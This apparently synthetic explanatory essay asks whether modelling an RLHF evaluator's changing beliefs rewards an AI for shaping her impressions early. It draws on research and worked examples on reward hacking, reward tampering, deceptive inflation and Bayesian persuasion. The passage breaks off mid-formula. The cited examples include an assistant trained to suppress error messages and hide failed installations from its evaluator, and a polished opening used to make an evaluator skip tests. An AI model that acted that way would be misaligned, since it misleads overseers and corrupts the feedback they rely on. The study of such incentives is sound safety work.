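# Does modelling an overseer's changing beliefs make the overseer a target for manipulation?

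## Background: reward models and evaluators whose impressions change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it for goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as being helpful, and it has been central to making chatbots. The person or AI model whose judgement supplies the training signal is called the evaluator, or overseer. An evaluator who works with a system for an hour forms a view of it, and that view affects how she judges the last few minutes. Some researchers want to include a model of this changing view in the training process. The worry is that the system then learns to influence her view instead of improving its work.

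### The training loop

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) breaks the method into three steps. First, evaluators give feedback on samples of an AI system's output. Developers then train a second AI model, the reward model, to predict this feedback, including for output that no evaluator has seen. Finally, they adjust the system so that its output gets a higher score from the reward model. In practice, developers repeat these steps, because training changes the system's output and the old feedback no longer covers it.

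Developers use a reward model largely to save money. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, adds that people score outputs inconsistently, so developers show them two outputs and ask which is better. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two outputs, the usual assumption is that an evaluator prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Developers fit the reward model by finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. They then train the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Without that penalty, Casper and colleagues note, language models often produce nonsense. Some newer methods, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reviews, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, so they are still affected by any flaws in the comparisons.

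A reward model learns to predict what evaluators approve of, which can differ from what is beneficial. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early case in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was grasping the ball. A more accurate reward model would not have helped, since it would only have predicted this mistaken approval better.

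### Five turns with one evaluator

Suppose an assistant repairs a payroll program for an accountant. At turn one, it explains what it thinks is wrong and proposes a plan. At turns two to four, it edits the code and answers questions. At turn five, it hands over the repaired program, and the accountant, who is the evaluator, rates the whole job from one to ten.

A turn consists of an action by the assistant and the response to it, such as a reply or an error message. The trajectory is the full record of the turns. The policy is the rule that picks the next action given the record so far; for a chatbot, it is the language model. The return is the total reward for a trajectory. *Self-Credit* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, uses a typical set-up in which the agent gets a single reward of zero or one after its final answer. The accountant's rating works the same way, so the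 return here is that rating.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a recommender system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the theories at first, so the first showing scores −100, but it also converts him, and each later showing scores +100. The best policy depends on the optimisation horizon, which is the number of steps training counts when it scores an action. If the horizon is longer than two steps, the policy with the highest total always shows Bob the theories, whereas training that scores one step at a time would favour leaving him alone because of the initial loss. Ordinary reward maximisation over a long enough horizon is sufficient to produce this behaviour, without anyone building a model of Bob.

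Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which turns deserve credit for a single overall rating. A common approach is to give every turn the same credit, which is crude. A failed attempt may contain many useful steps, as *TRACE* (2026) points out, and training on the outcome alone penalizes them along with the mistake that caused the failure. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) warns that a single final reward can over-credit the last step or under-credit the decisions that led up to it.

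For the payroll assistant, equal credit means that a rating of nine reinforces everything it did before the rating, including a charming opening. If charming openings don't affect ratings, this reinforcement should average out over many trajectories, since they will come before low ratings as often as before high ones. It won't average out if they raise ratings.

### How turn one reaches the rating at turn five

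Write b_t for the evaluator state: what the accountant believes, trusts or feels at turn t. (The term that Carroll and colleagues use is "cognitive state", and they put into it anything that affects how a person evaluates the AI's actions.) The update rule f turns the state at one turn and the new evidence e_t into the state at the next:

b_{t+1} = f(b_t, e_t)

After the rule is applied four times, the evidence from turn one has passed through b_2, b_3 and b_4 into b_5, the accountant's state when she gives her rating.

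Suppose b_t is the chance that she will accept the finished program without running her own tests. It starts at 0.2. A plain opening leaves it there, a confident and polished one raises it to 0.6, and the middle turns do not change it. The finished program has a hidden flaw that she will find if she tests it. She gives the program a 4 if she finds the flaw and a 9 if she doesn't test. Her expected rating is therefore 4 + 5b_5, which is 5 after the plain opening and 7 after the polished one, for the same program.

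Those two points are the reward for early shaping, which means acting in early turns to change how the evaluator will judge later ones, without improving the work. The polished opening also halves the reward for removing the flaw, from four points to two, because a program without the flaw gets a 9 after either opening.

If the assistant's diagnosis at turn one was right and the accountant checked it, she has good reason to trust the assistant more at turn five, so dependence on turn one is not a fault in itself. But early impressions can also persist when they don't deserve that weight, though how strongly they persist is an empirical question.

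Most work on reward learning does not model evaluators whose impressions change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found that the usual assumption is a sum of independent rewards, one per step, and it lists only a few exceptions. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) give the most explicit alternative in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. They make the reward at each step depend on what happens at that step and on a hidden state, which a rule updates from one step to the next. Their reward model is trained only on trajectories and total ratings, and has to infer both the step rewards and the update rule.

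They tested this with a neural network with memory. In one toy problem, each step turns a hidden dial up or down, and the reward is the dial's position times a visible number. A model that scored each step independently predicted the total rewards with a mean squared error of 5.49, while one of the models with memory had an error of 0.11. Ignoring history can therefore make predictions much less accurate when rewards depend on it. But a program generated all the ratings from hidden states that fit in one or two numbers, so the result doesn't show that anyone can recover an accountant's trust from her star ratings.

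In their formulation, the evaluator also never intervenes. The accountant does, because she replies to the assistant as it works. If she trusts it, she may ask fewer questions at turn three, which changes the work as well as the rating. Carroll and colleagues' formalism allows for this, since the person's state and the state of the world can change together in response to what the AI does.

A designer might want such a model because ratings otherwise mix the quality of the work with the evaluator's history. If two accountants give the same program a 5 and a 7, a reward model that ignores the conversation would treat the difference as noise or as evidence about some irrelevant feature of the program. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which evaluators agreed with one another or with researchers only 63% to 77% of the time, and note that current techniques treat such differences as noise.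 Some of the disagreement presumably comes from differences in the evaluators' histories.

Early and colleagues give two everyday examples: a personal assistant robot whose owner's mood varies from day to day, and a holiday planner that learns from customers' star ratings. These ratings depend heavily on the best and last moments of the holiday, so a planner that has learned this bias could spend the budget on those moments. In a footnote, the researchers ask whether an agent should maximise ratings with the bias or without it, and leave the question to others. A designer can use the same model of the evaluator either to raise her ratings or to correct them for bias, and the choice matters a great deal.

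### Hacking, tampering, persuasion and manipulation

"Reward hacking" is the broadest of several overlapping terms for what might go wrong. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues use it for any case where a system does well on a badly specified objective without doing the intended task. An example would be a payroll program that passes the accountant's tests but still miscalculates pay.

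*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, which excludes merely gaming a reward function. An assistant that edits the file where the accountant's rating is stored is tampering with the reward. Belief tampering means changing an evaluator's beliefs in unintended ways because this raises the reward, for instance by leading the accountant to think that she need not test anything. The boundary between the two is not sharp. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to collect more "likes", and they would count this as reward tampering if it is true and the intended task is to serve useful content.

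*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what someone believes or does. The study calls it rational persuasion when it works through relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can examine, and manipulation when it deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason. Deception, which deliberately causes false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. The assistant uses rational persuasion if it wins the accountant's trust with a test case she can run herself, but winning her trust by sounding confident is closer to manipulation.

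Philosophers disagree about how to draw that last line, and three of their disputes matter here. One is about whether manipulation has to be covert. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats covertness as one of four dimensions of manipulation, along with incentives, intent and harm. Some philosophers go further and define manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though both are hard to miss. A charming opening is also visible, and it affects the rating whether or not the accountant notices the charm.

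The requirement of intent is harder to apply to algorithms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests variations of a website and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. It may settle on tricks that would plainly be manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers drop the requirement of intent in such cases, and others say the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper, suggests inferring intent from the designers' aims or the foreseeable effects.

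For training, incentive is probably the more useful notion. Carroll and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour exists when the behaviour would increase the reward a system receives during training. They stress that a system can have an incentive and never act on it, because it had too little data or training. A proof that some objective rewards early shaping therefore does not show that trained systems do it, and the incentive may still exist when a system behaves well in an experiment.

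Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which undermines a person's reasoning regardless of the outcome, from outcome harm. The European Union's AI Act covers outcome harm, since it prohibits certain manipulative practices only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. An accountant who was charmed into accepting a program that happens to be correct has lost nothing she would notice. But her rating has become a less reliable guide to the program's quality, and the next round of training relies on that rating.

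### The question as an experiment

Researchers could test for early shaping without settling any of this. They would train two copies of the same assistant with the same tasks, evaluators and amount of training. One copy's reward model would have no explicit b_t, while the other's would track b_t with a learned update rule. Fresh evaluators would then rate identical finished programs, each paired with either copy's opening turns or a neutral opening. The difference in ratings would measure early shaping. People who have not seen the conversations would separately check the programs each copy writes, to see whether the work itself got better.

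Counting suspicious phrases seems a poor substitute, though it would be easier. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's minds. A better supplementary check is to retrain the model with evaluators whose trust is not affected by polish. If the polished openings disappear, the model had learned to produce them because of their effect on trust.

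If both copies shape early impressions equally, evaluators are open to manipulation, but modelling their state has added nothing to it. This is quite possible, because a reward model with no explicit b_t may still learn the value of a polished opening if it reads the whole conversation. Even one that scores each turn separately can learn to reward polish if polished openings go with high ratings in its data. A fair comparison therefore requires stating which of these reward models is the baseline.

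There are also reasons to expect a difference. One design that Early and colleagues tried scores each step by how much it changes the predicted total, which would reward the payroll assistant's opening immediately for the trust it wins. Their set-up also feeds the hidden state to the policy, so an assistant trained this way could read the accountant's current trust and time its actions accordingly. A designer who knows b_5, however, could try to subtract its effect from the rating. The question is therefore whether adding a model of the evaluator's state produces more early shaping than the same training without one.

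## Two ways a reward can use the evaluator's beliefs

Whether a model of the evaluator's state encourages early shaping depends largely on what a designer does with it. An evaluator can only react to what she sees, so let o_t stand for what she sees at turn t. It takes the place of the evidence e_t in the update rule:

b_{t+1} = f(b_t, o_t)

The assistant may do things at turn t that never appear in o_t, such as editing a file the evaluator doesn't open. It may also add things to o_t that reveal little about the work, such as a confident summary.

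A designer who has an estimate of f can use it to predict the evaluator's rating and train the assistant to raise that prediction. This rating-predicting reward equals the rating she will probably give, including any mistakes she makes. If she gives a single rating at the end, based on her impression at that point, the assistant is trained to improve that impression.

A belief-correcting reward uses an estimate of the evaluator's beliefs to interpret ratings she has already given. The designer works out what she believed had happened when she gave each rating, uses this to infer her values from the ratings, and then scores what actually happened by those values.

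In the robot-hand case from the previous section, a rating-predicting reward gives a high score to a hand that only seems to be grasping the ball. A belief-correcting reward uses the evaluators' approval as evidence that people like grasping, so it gives the same hand a low score.

### Rewards that contain the person's state

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of rewards that depend on the evaluator's internal state. Its main example is a person reading text from a language model. Her internal state might be an emotional reaction, or her confidence, from 0 to 1, that the text is heading towards a coherent response. The reward at each step is her satisfaction, which depends on the text so far, the next piece of text and her internal state. The system's goal is to maximise the expected sum of these rewards.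 The theory doesn't represent the text's quality separately, so satisfaction counts in full whether it comes from better text or a better mood.

Nobody observes the evaluator's internal states, so the researchers replace the rule that generates them with a probability distribution over her current state, given everything visible so far. They prove that any policy that chooses actions from the visible history has the same expected reward under both descriptions. A reward model that predicts her satisfaction perfectly from the whole transcript therefore creates the same incentives as one with an explicit b_t. A developer can end up with a reward model of this kind unintentionally, by training a large model on complete conversations and their final ratings.

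The explicit state may affect how much data the system needs. Kausik and colleagues bound the regret of their algorithms, which is the total reward lost while learning compared with the best policy. For two algorithms that model the problem explicitly, one part of the bound grows polynomially with the length of the interaction, but it would grow exponentially if they treated every possible history as a separate state. These are worst-case guarantees, and a third algorithm that works from full histories can do better on some problems. Still, the bounds suggest that an explicit model could lead a system to exploit order effects after fewer ratings, even if a system with a general reward model would eventually exploit them too.

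A hidden state in the reward can be harmless. In one task that Early and colleagues used, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone, and the amount depends on how long it has already spent in a charging zone, which is a legitimate part of the task. An assistant that spends its first turn winning trust and gets higher ratings later has the same mathematical structure. The researchers note that the hidden state can be a fact about the world or about the person. Trajectories and total ratings look the same in either case, so a designer needs other information to tell whether the agent is doing part of its task or winning the evaluator's trust.

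### A three-turn example

Suppose the evaluator's impression is a number between 0 and 1. At each turn it moves part of the way towards q_t, the apparent quality of that turn:

b_{t+1} = b_t + a_t (q_t − b_t)

The step sizes a_1, a_2 and a_3 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so she reacts strongly to the opening and has largely made up her mind by turn three. Working through the three updates gives her final impression:

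b_4 = 0.252 b_1 + 0.378 q_1 + 0.27 q_2 + 0.1 q_3

The weight on turn one is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, because each later update overwrites part of the first impression. These step sizes are made up. The next section covers experiments on how much weight people give to early evidence.

The assistant has one unit of effort. It can polish its message at turn one, which raises that turn's apparent quality by 0.3 and leaves its real quality unchanged. Or it can do real work at turn three, which raises that turn's apparent and real quality by 0.4 each. The table shows how much each choice adds to three possible rewards.

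| Reward | Polish at turn one | Real work at turn three |
|---|---|---|
| Final impression, b_4 | 0.113 | 0.04 |
| Plain average of apparent quality | 0.1 | 0.133 |
| Plain average of real quality | 0 | 0.133 |

The plain average of apparent quality favours the work. Adding a model of how the evaluator updates her beliefs reverses the choice, because the reward that tracks her impression favours polish by almost three to one.

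The plain average is still vulnerable, since it gives 0.1 for an opening that improves nothing. It would also favour polish over real work that added less than 0.3. This is because appearances can mislead the evaluator, whether or not anyone models her beliefs. Tracking her beliefs raises that threshold to 1.13 for work at turn three, which is impossible to reach on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the assistant could do the same work at turn one, the work would score 0.151 under the tracked reward, higher than the polish. The harm is therefore greatest on tasks where the valuable work has to come late, such as testing a payroll program, which nobody can do before the program exists.

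A plain average is a somewhat artificial baseline, because developers would normally fit a reward model to ratings. They could fit one to this evaluator's final impressions that scores each turn separately, without using its position. If the quality of the three turns varies independently and by similar amounts, the best single weight is the average of the three true weights, about 0.249. Polish then earns 0.075 and the real work earns 0.1, so this model favours the work. A reward model that scores the whole transcript recovers the true weights, so it predicts her ratings more accurately but creates a worse incentive, because it favours polish.

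### What early shaping depends on

Four features of the example together make the polished opening worthwhile: the order of the evidence matters, training optimizes across turns, the assistant controls part of what the evaluator sees, and the objective includes her state. Changing any one of these features can remove the problem.

With step sizes of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, each turn gets a weight of one third. The evaluator still updates her impression each turn and the reward still models it, but the tracked reward equals the plain average. If every step size is 0.5, the weights are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Polish at turn one then earns 0.038 and the work earns 0.2, so tracking her impression discourages early polish more than the plain average does. These weights would also make polish at turn three very attractive. A tracked reward therefore favours early shaping only if the evaluator gives early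 turns extra influence. That influence need not be a fixed weight. In the payroll example, early trust mattered because it made the accountant less likely to run her own tests.

The optimisation horizon also has to reach from turn one to the final rating, because an assistant that gets no credit at turn one for the effect on b_4 has no reason to polish. But a short horizon removes this incentive only if the immediate score leaves out her impression. The polish raises her impression by 0.18 immediately after turn one, and part of this fades later. If the designer scores each turn by how much it changes her impression, even training that looks one step ahead will reward the polish. A later section covers training objectives that avoid this.

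Polish also works only because the assistant writes what she sees at turn one. If she saw only the results of tests it couldn't alter, q_1 would equal the real quality. Most assistants have partial control over what an evaluator sees, since they choose what to mention and how to describe it.

In the last row of the table, the objective doesn't include the evaluator's state. She is as impressionable as before, but impressing her early doesn't increase the reward. This works only if someone measures real quality. Where nobody can, a belief-correcting reward is meant to recover it from the ratings.

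### What standard training learns from a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator who sees only a log of the work, while the system she is judging sees everything. Let G be the true return, the total value of what happened by her own standards. After reading the log, she has a belief about what might have happened and judges the log by the average value of G under that belief. Call this average G_obs.

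They prove that, given unlimited comparisons and a log fully determined by events, standard RLHF favours the policy with the highest expected G_obs. Ordinary training therefore already rewards work for how good it looks to the evaluator, even when nobody has tried to model her beliefs.

The two returns can differ in either direction. Her overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and her underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each is zero when the difference goes the other way. The researchers define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the truly best one:

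- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and also a higher average G_obs. It looks better partly because it misleads her more.
- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true return. It corrects her pessimism at a cost that isn't worth paying.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes, but spends the whole hour going through it in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The advisor is better informed, but this is a poor use of the hour. They prove that when standard RLHF and the true return favour different policies, the RLHF policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the policy with the highest true return.

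A small example of theirs makes the incentive concrete. An assistant installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and can then try to install a second package. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can suppress error messages so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log, and hiding a failure costs the evaluator a further amount r. If the log reports the driver and nothing else, she can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. Let p be the probability she gives to a hidden failure. The log then looks worth 1 − p(5 + r) to her, while an openly reported failure is worth −4. Hiding looks better whenever

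p < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, hiding failures looks better unless she is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and p is 0.5. Trying it and hiding any failure looks worth 4.5 on average but is really worth 3, while trying it and reporting openly is worth 3.5. When the researchers ran standard training on this case with a simulated evaluator, the assistant learned to hide its failures.

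Making the evaluator more suspicious does not solve the problem. Suppose p is 0.9 and the installation succeeds only one time in ten. The best choice is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1, but the evaluator values stopping at −4.4 because she suspects a hidden failure. Trying the installation and reporting openly is worth −2.5, and she values it correctly. Standard training produced an assistant that tried the installation. This is overjustification, in which the assistant takes a bad gamble because a visible failure looks better to the evaluator than silence.

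These results cover part of what happens in a long conversation. In this theory, the evaluator forms one belief from the complete log. That belief can be wrong in any way, including by giving too much weight to the first line, but Lang and colleagues assume that she is otherwise stateless. They contrast this with the work of Kausik and colleagues, where an emotional state can change how she judges the same events. Lang and colleagues also show that the gap between G_obs and G disappears, on average, if she knows the system's exact policy and reasons perfectly. For example, if she knew that every opening would be polished, she would discount the polish.

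A designer who knows the evaluator's beliefs can use them during training. The researchers did this in four cases like the ones above, where they had programmed the beliefs themselves. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, and training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine the correct return.

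In the fourth case, the assistant still learned to hide failures. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has suppressed error messages, so her choices reveal only the average value of those two outcomes. A return function that assigns a very high value to successful installations with suppressed errors fits all her feedback but rewards suppressing them.

Lang and colleagues call this leftover freedom the ambiguity. It consists of all the changes to the return that would leave all the evaluator's choices unchanged. Ambiguity seriously limits belief-correcting rewards. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behaviour than maximising how good the behaviour looks to the evaluator.

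### Working back from ratings to values

The belief in that theory is a probability distribution over complete histories, which nobody could write down for a real task. Lang and Forré replace it with beliefs about features, which are properties that the evaluator cares about. Each trajectory has a true strength for every feature. A feature belief function gives the strengths that she believes are present in what she sees. If R_i is how much she likes feature i, then

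true return = sum over i of (true strength of i) × R_i

rating = sum over i of (believed strength of i) × R_i

The same R_i appear in both lines, so a designer who knows what the evaluator believed can solve the second line for the R_i and then substitute them into the first line, along with the true strengths.

One of their examples is an evaluator who reviews code and cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. Suppose valid code is worth 2 to her and a vulnerability is worth −5. She reviews a valid program, misses its vulnerability and rates it 2. A reward model that assumes she saw everything gives the vulnerability no penalty. The designer's belief model shows that she saw no vulnerability, so the designer reads the 2 as the value of valid code.

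This avoids a wrong conclusion but doesn't yet reveal the −5. If she never notices a vulnerability in any program she rates, her ratings don't show how much she dislikes them. A reward that gives extra credit for vulnerabilities would fit the ratings just as well. If she also notices a vulnerability in another valid program and rates that program −3, the designer can infer from the difference between 2 and −3 that a vulnerability is worth −5. The designer can then correct the first program's score from 2 to −3, even though the evaluator still hasn't found its vulnerability.

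Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity remains. This is guaranteed if the designer can build the true features of every possible trajectory by adding and subtracting the combinations of features she believed she saw. In practice, she must notice each kind of possible flaw at least some of the time, which is much less demanding than noticing every flaw. Prior knowledge can also fill gaps. In another of their examples, a designer infers a child's taste in stories from four ratings, but needs only three if the designer already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

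The remaining difficulty is that nobody has a list of the features a real person uses. The researchers show that a designer can use a substitute model that covers the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of returns and ratings the true model can. If the substitute is also complete, any reward that explains the ratings gives the right return. But a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so its generality can make completeness harder to achieve.

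They propose to build such a substitute from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Their reason for thinking this could work is that researchers have found many human concepts in these models' internal activity in a simple, linear form. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give a model only what the evaluator saw, and adapt it so that its internal activity reflects how she would understand it.
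2. Fit a set of weights that predicts her ratings from this activity.
3. Apply the same weights to the internal activity of a capable model that reads the complete record, and use the result as the reward.

The researchers did not test their proposal, and they acknowledge that its first step is the most speculative. If the evaluator's only problem is missing information, the same capable model can fill both roles, since it lacks that information too. If she also misunderstands some of what she sees, they suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. A prompt might change what the model writes without changing its internal activity, and the correction would then fail.

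### When the belief model is wrong

Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred return. Their bound gets looser as the feedback gets closer to being ambiguous, so a slight error could matter a great deal when the evaluator hardly ever notices some kind of flaw.

Larger errors in the belief model can undo the correction. Suppose the designer in the code example wrongly assumes that the evaluator noticed the vulnerability in the program she rated 2. If other ratings have already shown that valid code is worth 2 to her, the designer will conclude that she doesn't mind vulnerabilities. Standard RLHF makes this mistake by default, because it assumes that evaluators see everything. A belief-correcting reward with a poor belief model may therefore be no better than a standard RLHF reward.

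In the three-turn example, an error can leave an incentive for early shaping. Suppose the designer uses a cruder correction and subtracts the estimated effect of the polish from the evaluator's rating. The designer thinks the evaluator's first step size is 0.4, but it is really 0.6. The estimated effect is 0.076 and the real one is 0.113, so the correction removes only two thirds of the reward for polish. The remaining 0.038 is almost equal to the 0.04 that real work earns at turn three.

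Training could make such errors worse because it favours whatever raises the score. If the designer underestimates the effect of some openings more than others, the assistant will tend to learn those openings. Lang and Forré mention a related concern that training changes which behaviours occur, which can lead to large losses even if the inferred return looked accurate before training.

Both papers largely set aside the case where the assistant chooses what the evaluator sees. Lang and colleagues assume that her observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the assistant's actions. Their example of a case this leaves out is a future system that manages someone's assets and tells them the value is rising when it is falling. Lang and Forré take the set of observations as fixed. They also assume that the model that assigns the final score can read the complete trajectory,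 which they acknowledge may be unrealistic in complex environments. If that model has to rely on the assistant's account of the work, it is in effect a second evaluator whose beliefs the assistant can also influence.

An assistant with this much control could also limit what the designer learns. The correction in the code example depended on the evaluator noticing one vulnerability. If training teaches the assistant to hide its flaws well, fewer of her ratings will show how much she minds them.

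### Beliefs about the system being judged

The beliefs discussed so far are about what the system did. Evaluators also have beliefs about how capable it is, and these can affect their feedback even when they see everything it did.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate this with a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver but dangerous for a poor one. A person comparing two clips of the car has to guess how well it will drive after training. In their model, she prefers the clip whose actions would turn out better if the car went on to drive as well as she expects.

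In a test of this, people recruited online compared fifteen pairs of clips from a driving simulator. All the clips showed legal driving, and in each pair one was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well and overtaking safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group watched no video. Those who saw the crashes chose the cautious clips more often than those who saw the good driving (p = 0.015).

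The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers started with 259 participants and analysed 46 in each group, after excluding many who failed attention checks. They also used only answers given with extreme confidence. The study is reasonable evidence that an earlier impression can change later preferences, but it gives only a rough idea of how much.

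This shift is sensible if the car really does drive badly, so it shouldn't be treated simply as a bias to remove. Dandekar and colleagues argue that labellers should ideally have accurate beliefs about what the system will be able to do after training. They tested this in a small grid with cliffs, where the agent moved at random some of the time and simulated labellers assumed some rate of random moves. Accurate beliefs gave the best results at three of the four rates they tried. When the agent made no random moves, the average return was 7.92 if the labeller assumed this and 1.71 if the labeller assumed a 30% rate. The exception was the 10% rate, where the average return was 3.11 if the labeller assumed no random moves and 1.47 if the labeller assumed the correct rate.

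A belief-correcting reward therefore has to separate beliefs that distort the evaluator's judgement from beliefs that inform it. The driving study also differs from early shaping because the experimenters chose the videos, and both clips in each pair showed the same car. A better opinion of the car changes which kind of driving the evaluator prefers, without raising the scores of both clips. In the three-turn example, however, the polished opening raises the final rating. Comparing two continuations of the same conversation might cancel some of that advantage, but it wouldn't help if the opening had also made the evaluator less careful.

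Past performance can also push feedback in the opposite direction. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells. They told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The dog behaved that way for two rounds, and in the third round every dog took the same safe but indirect route. The study compared participants' ratings of the dog's first step in that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

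The average rating was 9.8 when the dog had been bad before, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good. People praised the step when it was an improvement and otherwise punished it. Only the group with the bad dog differed significantly from the others, so the study doesn't show that better past performance steadily lowers ratings.

An agent that treats this feedback as a reward to maximise has a reason to behave badly at first, because the same step earns 28 points more after poor behaviour. This is also early shaping, but here the agent gains by lowering expectations. Whether this would increase its total reward depends on how severely people punish the bad rounds. The researchers cite earlier studies in which agents that maximised human feedback fell into cycles of behaviour that kept earning praise without completing the task.

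MacGlashan and colleagues respond by treating the feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent would usually do in that situation. Praise for a modest step then means "better than before", and the agent makes that step more likely without trying to collect as much praise as possible. As the step becomes normal, its advantage falls to zero, so the praise should fade. They prove that this method converges to a policy that is at least locally optimal, provided that people's feedback does follow the advantage. They also used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours.

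The method has the same weak point as other belief-correcting approaches. A trainer can't look inside the agent to see its usual behaviour, so has to estimate it from what the agent has done so far. An agent that could plan across rounds might still influence that estimate.

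## How far an early impression moves a later judgement

The polished opening worked in the three-turn example because the evaluator gave turn one too much weight. Whether real evaluators do the same depends on how they update their beliefs, what they can check and whether they keep checking. A perfectly rational evaluator is a useful starting point because some kinds of influence work even on her.

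### An evaluator who reasons perfectly

Bayes' rule is the ideal form of the update rule f. The evaluator multiplies the odds she gives a claim by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the accountant thinks her payroll program is as likely to be right as wrong, so the odds are 1. The program passes a test that a correct program is three times as likely to pass as an incorrect one, and the odds rise to 3. Then a colleague reports an odd payslip, which is half as likely if the program is correct as if it is not, and the odds fall to 1.5, or a 60% chance. If she hears about the payslip first, the odds go from 1 to 0.5 and then to the same 1.5, so there is no order effect.

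Confident wording doesn't change the evaluator's odds either, provided she knows that the assistant opens confidently whether or not its program works. The opening then has a likelihood ratio of 1. If she believes that only good assistants sound confident, she will raise her odds, and the error will be in that belief rather than in her arithmetic.

Nor can the assistant shift her belief on average. If H is the claim and s is any piece of evidence she might see, then

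sum over s of P(s) × P(H | s) = P(H)

If evidence could make an overseer more confident, there must also be a chance that it will make her less confident, and the two possibilities balance exactly once weighted by their probabilities. This is why Lang and colleagues found that an evaluator who reasons perfectly and knows the system's policy makes no error on average.

The same isn't true of her decisions. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and she and the prosecutor both start from a 30% chance of guilt. The prosecutor must report his findings honestly, but he chooses what to investigate. The judge always acquits if he learns nothing, and convicts 30% of the time if he learns for certain whether the defendant is guilty.

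The prosecutor's best investigation always incriminates the guilty, but it also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people. She knows that the other 40 are innocent. Her belief in guilt still averages 30% across the 100 cases, and she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Yet she gets only 70 cases right, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without a hearing.

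The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision flips at a threshold. If his payoff rose in a straight line with her belief, he would gain nothing, since he can't change her average belief. Likewise, if the accountant's rating rises in proportion to her confidence in the program, the assistant gains nothing by choosing the tests cleverly. If she simply accepts or rejects the program, the assistant can gain by choosing the tests, as the prosecutor does. The best tests for it are those that pass every correct program and as many flawed ones as she will tolerate.

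### What a sequence adds

The prosecutor commits to one investigation in advance, but an assistant usually produces evidence bit by bit and can decide what to do next based on the results so far. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model this case as an informer, such as a drug company, who pays for research and publishes the results as they arrive. An evaluator then approves or rejects the drug. The informer decides only when to stop the research, and can't design it or hide any results.

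If the informer can make only one take-it-or-leave-it request, it keeps gathering evidence while the results are middling and gives up if they become too discouraging. Otherwise, it asks for approval as soon as the evidence is just strong enough for the evaluator to grant it.

Stopping at the right moment is enough to reproduce the prosecutor's success. Let the evaluator start at 30% and approve at 50%, and let the informer give up if her belief falls to L. Because her average belief can't change, the chance of reaching approval is

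(0.3 − L) / (0.5 − L)

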